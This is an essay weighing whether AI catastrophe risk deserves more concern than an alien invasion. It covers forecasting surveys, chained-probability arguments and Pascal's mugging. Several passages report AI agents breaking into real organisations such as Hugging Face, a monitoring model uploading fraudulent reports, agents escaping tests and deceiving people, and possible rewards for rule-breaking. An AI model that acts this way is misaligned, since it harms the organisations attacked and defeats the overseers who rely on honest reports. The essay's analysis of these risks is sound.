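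Thorstad points out that developers don't choose a machine's preferences at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the road, but a decent person's upbringing makes them unlikely to rob her. Training might similarly make an AI unlikely to have harmful preferences.

Thorstad seems to be right that the theorem can't prove a catastrophe is likely, and he doesn't claim to have proved that one is unlikely. His point about upbringing means the answer depends largely on training. If developers reliably reward honest work, the mathematics of possible preferences hardly matters. But if Bengio's guess is correct, some developers have unknowingly been rewarding successful rule-breaking. That would still be far from training a machine to disempower humanity, but it would make training less reassuring than Thorstad suggests.

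### Would people notice in time?

In 2026, OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents by the time of Financiarul's report. Most took place in May or June, but the company identified or published them months later. It also admitted that it could have acted sooner on warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. In October, a model assigned to check other AI systems tried to upload fraudulent reports.

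But people did find these cases and respond. OpenAI delayed the release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic said that its newer models were less likely to act destructively. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, came out in February, before most of this was known. It judged that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities they would need to escape human control, but not at a level that would let them do it.

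People who have seen the same evidence still disagree about whether such corrections will keep working. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on a popular technology podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who thinks the danger is overstated, with Yampolskiy, who thinks superintelligence can't be controlled permanently. Both agree about the current state of the technology and regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects gradual progress in which defences keep pace with threats, as they have with spam. Yampolskiy says that a single uncorrected failure could be the last, so the safeguards would have to work perfectly for a century or more. Every failure so far has been recoverable, which supports LeCun's view of current systems but is also what Yampolskiy would expect.

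People could also lose control to other people who use AI. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the focus on rogue machines has drawn attention away from the power that obedient ones would give their users. Someone who understands living things well enough to cure diseases may also know how to cause them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits in the 1990s, some of them trained scientists, and its leaders were trying to bring about the apocalypse, but its attacks killed only dozens of people. Nielsen fears that AI will supply the competence such groups have lacked. This could happen even if AI doesn't seek power or have aims that differ from ours, but it would require an extremely destructive technology that a small group could make and use. Nobody knows whether there is one.

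### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. After an invention becomes a product, businesses and governments reorganise around it slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and this gives society time to adapt. They also think people can control AI by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access, without first working out how to give it the right aims. They focus on how much power people hand over to AI, and they doubt that intelligence alone would let a machine seize it.

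The evidence from real work fits this picture well, as do METR's tests of judgement. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see AI fall short on open-ended tasks. Even parts of the break-ins look fairly ordinary. In one of the Google cases, the model guessed passwords, which people already know how to defend against.

But slow adoption offers less protection inside AI companies. They use their own systems immediately, including for AI research, where an intelligence explosion would begin. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Nielsen accepts that societies usually deal with the problems of a new technology as they arise, but warns that this works only if the technology improves slowly enough. He recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

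### An arrival that companies are paying for

Some people who defend the worry about AI have adopted the critics' comparison with aliens. Russell asks readers of *Human Compatible* to imagine that a superior alien civilisation sends a message saying it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an automatic out-of-office reply. The blogger Dynomight imagines a spaceship heading for Earth with unarmed aliens who have an IQ of 300, and asks whether we would be concerned.

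Omaar used aliens to make AI risk look silly, but AI is known to be coming and her aliens were not. Russell responded similarly to Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars, saying that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race there without considering what anyone would breathe. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving," in a post reported in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He wanted the industry to change course.

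The comparison works in some respects. It shows that we can have good reason to worry about more capable beings without knowing exactly how they would defeat us. It also captures how strange it is that companies are spending enormous sums and competing to be the first to bring the visitors here.

It works less well as evidence that they are coming. A message from space would be an observation, whereas Wang's statement is a forecast from someone whose company is trying to build the thing he describes. The message also gives a date, while the timing for AI is uncertain. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Most estimates have shortened since then, and the experts could easily be wrong in either direction.

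Talk of an IQ of 300 also takes for granted that AI will be better than us at everything, which is one of the main questions. IQ scores rank people against other people. On the usual scale, the cleverest of eight billion people would be expected to score about 195, so 300 doesn't correspond to anything anyone has measured. Current AI systems can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis but can't design a useful test of AI. They may become good at both, but the spaceship story gives no reason to think so.

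Aliens would arrive with aims formed somewhere we have never seen. People make AI, train it largely on human writing, and can test it, change it or decide not to release it. It also runs on computers and electricity that people supply. These differences should make AI easier to manage than aliens. But its ability to copy itself should make it harder to manage, since thirty AIs could become millions without waiting for children to grow up.

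### What anyone can do before it arrives

There is clearly productive work to do now about dangerous AI, though Ng doubted in 2015 that there was any. Developers can isolate their tests properly and read the records of their agents' actions within days rather than months. They can look for cheating that their scoring programs have rewarded, and check whether removing the reward changes the behaviour. Independent groups can repeat METR's investigation at other companies, preferably with less of the evidence removed. All of this would be worthwhile even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because agents have broken into real organisations.

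Some proposals involve much greater sacrifices and depend more heavily on the conjectures. Russell wants researchers to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives, which would require reworking the foundations of the field. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to avoid provoking a race with China, which in their view does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. The American congresswoman Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

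Researchers can test safeguards only on AI systems that exist, and a safeguard that keeps those under control may fail on a much more capable system, particularly if that system can tell when it is being tested. Researchers could learn something by checking whether each safeguard still works on the next, slightly stronger system, but that takes time, and competing companies may not wait for the results.

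## Can anyone say how probable these catastrophes are?

To check the parity argument directly, we would need the probabilities of an AI catastrophe and an alien invasion, or at least a way to tell which is larger. Researchers and forecasters have offered many probabilities for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of them. They ask what readers would think if the two of them predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing on Earth in the next ten years. Anyone sensible would want to see their evidence before believing the number.

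### Past cases, theory and judgement

Most estimates of risk come from past cases. An insurer works out a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, known as a reference class. Choosing the class takes some judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20% or so. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinctions of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. We can't learn from any of these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

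With a good theory, scientists can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that humanity has never experienced. They have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, for example, and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. This works because an asteroid is a purely physical system. The future of AI depends on inventions nobody has made yet and on how companies and governments behave, and no theory of these gives reliable probabilities. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by assuming that it needs as much computation as a brain. Even if they got the date right, we wouldn't know whether people would stay in control.

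Even plentiful data may not be enough. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks in which deadlier attacks become rarer very regularly. Extending that trend line to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But this assumes the trend holds far beyond the deadliest attack on record, and a slight bend in the line would make the chance at least 1,000 times smaller.

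That leaves estimates based on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call these "feelings dressed up as numbers", and their main evidence is how much the estimates differ.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on short-term questions). The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Members of each group disagreed widely too. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. The participants had four months to discuss their reasons and were given incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*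 that neither group materially changed the other's views.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be resolved. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. The superforecasters' larger error is weak evidence that they also underestimated the risk of extinction, because the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

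The institute also ran a smaller study in 2023 with 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were worried. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups agreed more when the question covered the next thousand years and a broader range of harms. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30%, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. Some of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the harm would happen and how severe it would be. Sceptics about alien invasion would be very unlikely to give it a 30% chance.

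### What a track record can reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor return to the example of aliens to explain why a forecaster's good record may not make a forecast of AI risk more credible. If someone who had predicted elections very well announced that aliens would land within a year, we wouldn't believe it, because skill at predicting elections has little to do with aliens. Similarly, nobody has a record of predicting anything much like extinction by AI.

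They add a mathematical difficulty. Imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always states it, while the other is cautious and never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cautious forecaster gives the wrong probability for only 1 event in 100, and then she is off by less than a percentage point.

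There are two common ways to score them. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score squares the gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The exact forecaster's average advantage is about 0.000025 per forecast under the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score. Luck typically moves a single score by about 0.3. Over N forecasts, the effect of luck on the average shrinks to 0.3/√N, so it falls to the size of the advantage only when

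N ≈ (0.3 / 0.000025)² ≈ 10⁸ for the logarithmic score

N ≈ (0.3 / 0.0000003)² ≈ 10¹² for the Brier score

Nobody will make a hundred million forecasts, let alone a trillion, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no one can detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare dangers.

This is slightly overstated, because in their example the two forecasters answer different questions, few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same questions, chance would affect their scores in much the same way, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every event had a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. The cautious forecaster's probabilities would add up to 10 expected events, but only about 5 would happen. Someone could run that test, but passing it would show skill with ordinary rare events, which might not carry over to AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock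 had themselves warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

### Why so many people say 10%

Larger surveys have asked AI researchers for the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the results of the next round, held in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%. The doubling probably exaggerates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Across all the wordings of the question, 51% of researchers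 gave at least 10%, so the median would have been below 10% if slightly fewer had done so.

Only about a tenth of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey replied, and those who did may not be typical. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of them gave a probability of 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Their answers about automation are also hard to reconcile. They gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098.

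The wording of a question can affect the answer more than who is asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to give the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". As titotal recounts, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower, so at least one of the two figures must be badly wrong.

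Estimates also depend on who is asked. Before the talks at a public event at Harvard, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). It was probably that high in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

The figure of 10% recurs in estimates of AI risk. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it," according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the researchers'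 question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with far less spread than among people. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including the published surveys.

These answers don't confirm one another, because they concern different things. Hubinger and Hinton were talking about extinction within ten years, while the researchers' question had no deadline and included outcomes that people survive. When people give the same number for such different things, they probably mean something like "worryingly possible". titotal suggests that a figure can come to look like a consensus when a prominent person offers it and others start from it in making their own estimates.

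### Is deep uncertainty reassuring?

The economist Tyler Cowen seems to find some comfort in our ignorance of the future. He points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, calls existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and concludes that we should go ahead with AI. Scott Alexander quotes him in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* and replies that having no idea what will happen is no reason to expect things to go well.

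Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship 100 miles long heading for Earth. We wouldn't know what it was going to do, but it would be absurd not to worry. Listing 100 possibilities, such as that the aliens are traders, missionaries or long dead, wouldn't show that there was only a 1% chance of their killing us. The possibilities needn't be equally likely, and anyone could lower the figure by inventing more harmless ones.

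Past cases don't settle the matter either. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of farming has killed humanity, which suggests that the risk is about zero. Alexander counters that each time our ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species, it wiped out the older one, which suggests a risk of about 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call such exchanges "reference class tennis". Neither comparison is close, because most inventions couldn't act by themselves, and earlier human species didn't design or test their successors.

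People can already see Alexander's starship, like the spaceship in the previous section, so it doesn't show that we should be alarmed by things nobody has seen. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a similar point by joking that a fleet of Vogons, the aliens who demolish Earth in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, could be on its way now, that nobody can prove otherwise, and that advanced AI might be our only hope of survival. If a bare possibility is enough to justify slowing AI down, then a different one can also justify speeding it up.

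The probability of an AI catastrophe seems easier to estimate than that of an alien one, because AI systems already exist and people can watch them improve. Nobody has seen the superintelligence that most of the worry is about, but forecasters can extrapolate from current systems. We can't even be confident that aliens exist, as the 2018 calculation about the Fermi paradox showed.

Alexander overreaches when he says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it 50%. Three statements, of which at most one can be true, would then have a combined probability of 150%. Ignorance can also push estimates too high. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows little about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be overconfident to give less than 5% to a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's figure is about 700 times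 too high. A commenter in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential Risk* put it well, saying that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

### Can governments do without a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor object partly on democratic grounds. They think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it wants to stop companies from openly releasing AI models, it must explain why, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not enough of an explanation.

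One reply is that governments can't avoid acting on some probability, because leaving AI alone is also a policy. Suppose a safety programme would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. By expected value, the programme is worth paying for if that chance is above 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. A government that turns it down for lack of evidence is acting as if the chance were lower. It doesn't need an exact figure to decide, because the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both well above 0.02%.

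A drastic policy is another matter. If a ban on advanced AI also halved the chance but cost $10 trillion, the chance would have to exceed 20%. The median forecasters in both groups would reject the ban, while the most worried quarter of the surveyed researchers might support it. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is strongest here, because the decision depends on a number that nobody can justify. (Counting all the people who might ever live would make the loss far larger and raise the problem of Pascal's wager, which the next section takes up.)

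They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a reply that seems fair, a reader of their essay called this a confident claim about something they consider too uncertain to forecast, and asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

Another reader pointed out that it is unclear what forecasters assume people will do to reduce the risk. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit us if nobody tries to deflect it. AI risk has no similar baseline, because companies already work on controlling their systems so they can sell them. A forecaster who says 1% may be counting on decades of safety work, in which case the low figure is no reason to cancel that work.

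The unreliability of these numbers doesn't seem to support the parity argument, because if nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, nobody knows that it is as unlikely as an alien invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor use aliens to show that a forecast needs reasons, which is a different point from Omaar's.

We can also sometimes rank two dangers without measuring either. The chance of meeting expanding aliens, from the earlier section on contact, was roughly 1 in 10 million per century. For the risk from AI to be that low, even the superforecasters' estimate would have to be about 38,000 times too high. It could be, since Ng got 1 in 10 million for AI by multiplying the probabilities of his three steps. But we would need an argument to show that the risk is so low, and the fact that nobody knows the probability doesn't show it.

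### Multiplying the steps

The most common way to argue that a catastrophe is improbable is to multiply together the probabilities of the assumptions it depends on. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the economist Robin Hanson complains that his opponent appeals only to uncertainty about how fast AI will advance, when the doomsday scenario needs several other assumptions as well. Each extra assumption makes a scenario less likely, so a scenario with many assumptions can be improbable even if none of them is improbable on its own.

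The political commentator Richard Hanania turns this into a calculation. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, he lists eight reasons why AI might not kill us and gives each a probability that he admits he made up. For example, he gives 35% to AI research stagnating indefinitely, 30% to alignment (giving AI the aims we want) turning out to be fairly easy, and 10% to AI simply being benevolent. The worriers are right only if all eight reasons fail:

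0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.12

He then allows a 40% chance that nothing could be done about the danger, and a further 40% chance that politics would get in the way. Multiplying 12% by 0.6 twice gives about a 4% chance that AI is an existential risk we can do something about.

Hanania concedes that some of his reasons overlap. His claim that AI won't seek power unless someone programs it to is arguably one way for alignment to be easy, and his claim that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns is close to his claim that we misunderstand what intelligence is. If we merge each of these pairs and keep the higher probability, the 12% becomes 22% and the 4% becomes 8%. He expects that a longer list would lower the figure, but then the figure partly depends on how many reasons someone was willing to list. Another error makes the figure too high, because he treats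 doom as certain if all eight reasons fail, though humanity might survive for a ninth.

Small disagreements about the steps also produce large disagreements about the result. If a catastrophe requires five steps, giving each a 50% chance makes the catastrophe 3% likely, while giving each an 80% chance makes it 33% likely. It would be hard to show that 50% is a better guess than 80% for a step such as "the system seeks power". *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits AI catastrophe into four steps and notes that nobody seems to have asked experts for the probability of each.

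Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. People often judge each step by itself instead, which gives the wrong answer when the steps have a common cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to control. If it is hard, each of the five steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step judged by itself then has a 50% chance, and multiplying gives 3%. The true figure is about 30%, because there is a 50% chance that AI is hard to control, and in that case all five steps happen 59% of the time.

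titotal describes a famous example. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won it. Unlikely things do happen, so his victory alone doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but Silver later acknowledged that it had been far too low. A candidate who survives the early stages has probably shown strengths that will help in the later ones.

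A chain of steps also describes only one route to an outcome. If there were ten independent routes to catastrophe, each with a 3% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 26%. But the routes to an AI catastrophe aren't independent, because nearly all require someone to build a very capable system. If the chance of that were 50%, no number of such routes could bring the total above 50%. Hanania's method is supposed to cover every route, but some of his reasons wouldn't prevent the misuse of obedient AI that Nielsen fears.

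Hanania thinks stories about machine intelligence deserve scepticism similar to that given to claims that UFOs are alien visitors. Anyone who believes those claims has to think that superintelligent aliens exist, that they want to visit us, that physics allows the journey, and that they consider it worth the effort. The aliens must also be able to cross interstellar space, yet be so clumsy that people keep photographing them, though only in grainy pictures.

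Multiplying separate guesses for each step makes the UFO story look too likely, because aliens who are good enough at engineering to get here should also be good at staying hidden. With AI, as with Ng's three steps, this method tends to make the outcome look too unlikely, because greater capability makes several steps more likely at once. It doesn't make every step more likely, though, since a more capable system may also understand better what we want.

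People can also watch some of the AI steps happen. If a chain has five steps, each with a 50% chance, and the first one happens, the chance of the whole chain doubles from about 3% to 6%. Nobody has been able to update the odds for aliens this way, because the first step is that they exist, and that hasn't been confirmed. Hanania also treats the two dangers differently in practice. He thinks a 4% chance is high enough for people to work on AI risk, and is glad that some do, as long as they look for technical fixes and don't lobby for government control.

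## If a tiny chance of a vast loss is enough, must every far-fetched danger be funded?

Ordinary reasoning is enough to justify worrying about a 4% chance of catastrophe. But some people argue that the stakes justify work on AI however small the chance is. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a similar argument in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He had met numerous people who thought that saving humanity was so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" made extinction charities the best ones to support. Yampolskiy's remark about the infinite value of the universe is much the same. If this reasoning works for AI, it should work just as well for alien invasions and for bombs that nobody knows how to build, which would make the parity argument strong.

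### Pascal's wager

In the 17th century the mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if you can't tell whether he exists. In a translation on the philosophy site The Partially Examined Life, he compares the question to a coin tossed at the far end of the universe, whose result we can't work out by reason. He argued that a believer who is right gains an eternity of happiness, while one who is wrong loses only some time and a few pleasures. Infinity multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinity, so belief has the higher expected value however unlikely it is that God exists.

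The many-gods objection is that Pascal considered only one god. Other religions also promise eternal rewards, some only to their own followers, and there could be a god who lets only atheists into heaven. Each of these gods has some chance of existing, so doing what any one of them rewards has infinite expected value. Comparing expected values doesn't favour even the most likely god, because a one-in-two chance of an infinite reward has the same expected value as a one-in-a-trillion chance.

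### The mugger in the alley

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, found a version that doesn't need infinity. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people otherwise. The number is too large to write in ordinary notation, but a special notation can express it in a few symbols. Yudkowsky had in mind a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a claim becomes less probable as its shortest description gets longer. A slightly longer description can name a vastly larger number, so the number of threatened deaths grows much faster than the threat's probability shrinks.

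Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retells the story as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value tomorrow. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of that. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times, but Pascal sensibly replies that he is much less likely to receive such a large sum. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely it is that he could and would keep any promise at all. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). Only now does the mugger name his price. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and in return he will get 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days:

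10^18 × 1/10^16 = 100 happy days

Pascal can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

The mugger wins because Pascal states his probability before the mugger chooses the reward. If Pascal had insisted that bigger promises were proportionally less believable, as he did when the mugger offered money, no promise would have been big enough to persuade him.

### Aliens as the rival gods

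Aliens and exotic weapons raise the same problem as the rival gods. Suppose a campaigner says that AI safety deserves money because there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that it will save 10^30 future lives. The expected value is 100 trillion lives. Someone who wants to build defences against aliens can claim the same chance of saving 10^31 lives, and an opponent of quantum weapons can claim 10^32. The money would then go to whoever claimed the largest number, without anyone having learned anything about AI, aliens or weapons.

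The rivals can also call for opposite actions, as with the imagined Vogon fleet that only advanced AI could stop. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made a similar point about the mugger, who might kill the people only if he got his five dollars. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. That seems true, but it makes the mugger's threat more likely than its opposite, and Yudkowsky had already pointed out that with stakes this large, even a minute difference between the probabilities settles the decision. The gods in the original wager cancel out because infinite stakes are all alike, whereas finite stakes would cancel only by a remarkable coincidence.

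So the many-gods objection shows that at such odds we have no idea which action is best, though it doesn't prove that the mugger's offer is worthless. Omaar's ridicule is fair against anyone who argues for work on AI from the stakes alone. That doesn't make AI and aliens equally worth worrying about, since there may be a better argument for one of them.

### Four ways to answer the mugger

Philosophers have suggested several ways to keep the wallet, and one way to feel better about losing it. Each has an awkward consequence.

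A person could limit how valuable any outcome can be. Bostrom's Pascal is easy to rob partly because, as he tells the mugger, his scale of value has no upper bound. If he thought nothing could be worth more than 10 billion happy days, the same 1 in 10 quadrillion chance would be worth at most a millionth of a day. But someone with such a limit must treat further benefits as almost worthless once things are good enough. If the limit also applies to losses, another billion deaths would hardly matter once a disaster was bad enough.

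A simpler approach is to ignore any chance below some threshold, as the philosopher Bradley Monton recommends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). The threshold will probably be arbitrary, and the result can depend on how we describe the danger. Suppose a government ignores chances below 1 in a million, and a huge asteroid has a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting Earth in any year. The government would take the asteroid seriously if it considered a whole year, but would ignore it if it considered each day separately, because the daily chance is about 1 in 37 million.

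Robin Hanson offered a third answer two days after Yudkowsky's post, in a comment cited by the archived encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging*. People have developed it into a penalty on claims of vast influence. If one person holds the fate of N people, only about one person in N can be in that position. Before you see any evidence, the chance that you are that person is therefore about 1 in N, which cancels the N lives at stake. For everyone now alive, N is about 8 billion. Thirty-three independent pieces of evidence, each doubling the odds, would raise that chance to about even, and an astronomer tracking an approaching asteroid would soon have more than that. With Yudkowsky's number, however, no evidence would be enough. Even if the mugger tore open the sky and showed you the prisoners, you would have to conclude that you were hallucinating.

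Hayden Wilkinson defends the remaining option, accepting the conclusion, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). One argument for it supposes that you are certain to save one life but can swap this for a 99% chance of saving ten. Each further swap multiplies the number of lives by ten and the chance by 0.99. Every swap looks like an improvement, but after 2,000 of them, your chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 500 million. To avoid ending up there, you have to refuse one of the swaps, and it is hard to say which. The argument is good, but anyone who accepts it also has to accept paying the mugger.

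Even someone who accepts that a tiny chance of a vast loss is enough wouldn't have to fund every far-fetched danger. They would fund whatever had the highest expected value, which might be a single project. None of the other answers removes the case for work on AI, provided the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, for example, the expected loss among people now alive is about 30 million lives. Capping the loss at 10 billion lives or ignoring chances below 1 in a million wouldn't change that figure. Hanson's penalty applies to the claim that you in particular will save everyone, not to the claim that AI is dangerous.

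### Shrinking a weak estimate

Karnofsky's answer is more useful for choosing between real projects because it accounts for how good the evidence is. He compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to every beer, each giving 3.66, the site's average. The same adjustment lowers the restaurant with three reviews to 3.97 and the other only to 4.70.

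Karnofsky thinks we should do something similar with estimates of how much good an action will do. We start with a prior, which is what we would expect before seeing the estimate. In his example it is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so most actions do a little good or a little harm. Then someone claims that an action has a value of X, with a typical error of s. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the adjustment for him. We average the prior and the claim, giving each a weight of one divided by the square of its standard deviation. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the claim gets 1/s², so:

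adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = X / (s² + 1)

Suppose a campaigner claims that a defence against aliens has a value of 1,000, but the estimate is so rough that its error is also 1,000. Its adjusted value is 1,000 / (1 + 1,000²), or about 0.001. A project with a claimed value of 10 and an error of 3 has an adjusted value of 10 / (1 + 3²), or 1, which is about 1,000 times as much. When the error is as large as the claim, a bigger claim has a lower adjusted value, so the mugger's threat against a trillion people counts for less than a threat against one.

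The adjustment doesn't penalise high stakes by themselves. If the error on the claim of 1,000 were only 3, its adjusted value would be 100. Campaigners should therefore try to reduce the error instead of inventing larger numbers, which seems the right incentive. For AI, that might mean testing whether a safeguard stops agents from breaking the rules, but nobody can run a comparable test of a defence against aliens.

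The weak point is the prior, since Karnofsky admits that priors are hard to justify and says he trusts his intuitions about such cases more than the formula. He believes that BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when it reduced the number of imaginary reviews it added. A bell curve also makes extraordinary successes almost impossible. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance of an action's value exceeding 10 is less than 1 in 10^23, yet a few people have done enormous good by inventing a vaccine or a better crop. A prior that allowed for such successes would shrink large claims less.

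The mugger might also get around the adjustment. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Jeffrey Sanford Russell, 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his probabilities. They consider a model in which his estimates are often wrong by a factor of 1,000. If he thinks a mugger has a 1 in a trillion chance of being honest, he should divide that probability by 225. He would then refuse an offer that seemed 100 times as valuable as his wallet, but accept one that seemed 1,000 times as valuable. In this model, he should also raise his very lowest estimates, since they are probably too low, so he ends up planning to refuse muggers who seem fairly honest and pay those who seem especially shifty.

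The two methods give different answers because Jeffrey Russell corrects only the probability, while Karnofsky treats the whole estimate as an unreliable measurement. Russell takes the promised reward at face value, so the mugger can always promise more. Karnofsky's approach seems better for judging charities and research programmes, where the claimed benefit is usually as doubtful as the chance of achieving it.

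### Is AI risk a wager of this kind?

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, thought so in a 2016 talk published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence*. He says, "Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism." He cites a passage in which Bostrom imagines all the happiness of one future life as a single teardrop of joy. The tears of everyone who might live could fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. Cegłowski objects that with so much at stake, it would never be rational to work on malaria, war or anything else. He had heard similar excuses under communism, when people had to put up with shortages because the world needed fixing first.

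Cegłowski's talk also compares AI risk to a claim about aliens. Visitors in strange robes come to your door with an unanswerable argument that a UFO will arrive in two years. You could examine the argument (the inside view), or notice that the visitors look like a cult and ignore them (the outside view). Cegłowski recommends giving the outside view some weight for AI as well. That is reasonable for someone who can't judge the argument, but the outside view depends on what the people making the argument are like, and AI risk now worries people who look nothing like a cult.

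Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (June 2026) still recommended the talk and quoted its claim that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". That claim was fair in 2016. Researchers can now watch agents escape from tests and deceive people, although they still can't experiment on a superintelligence.

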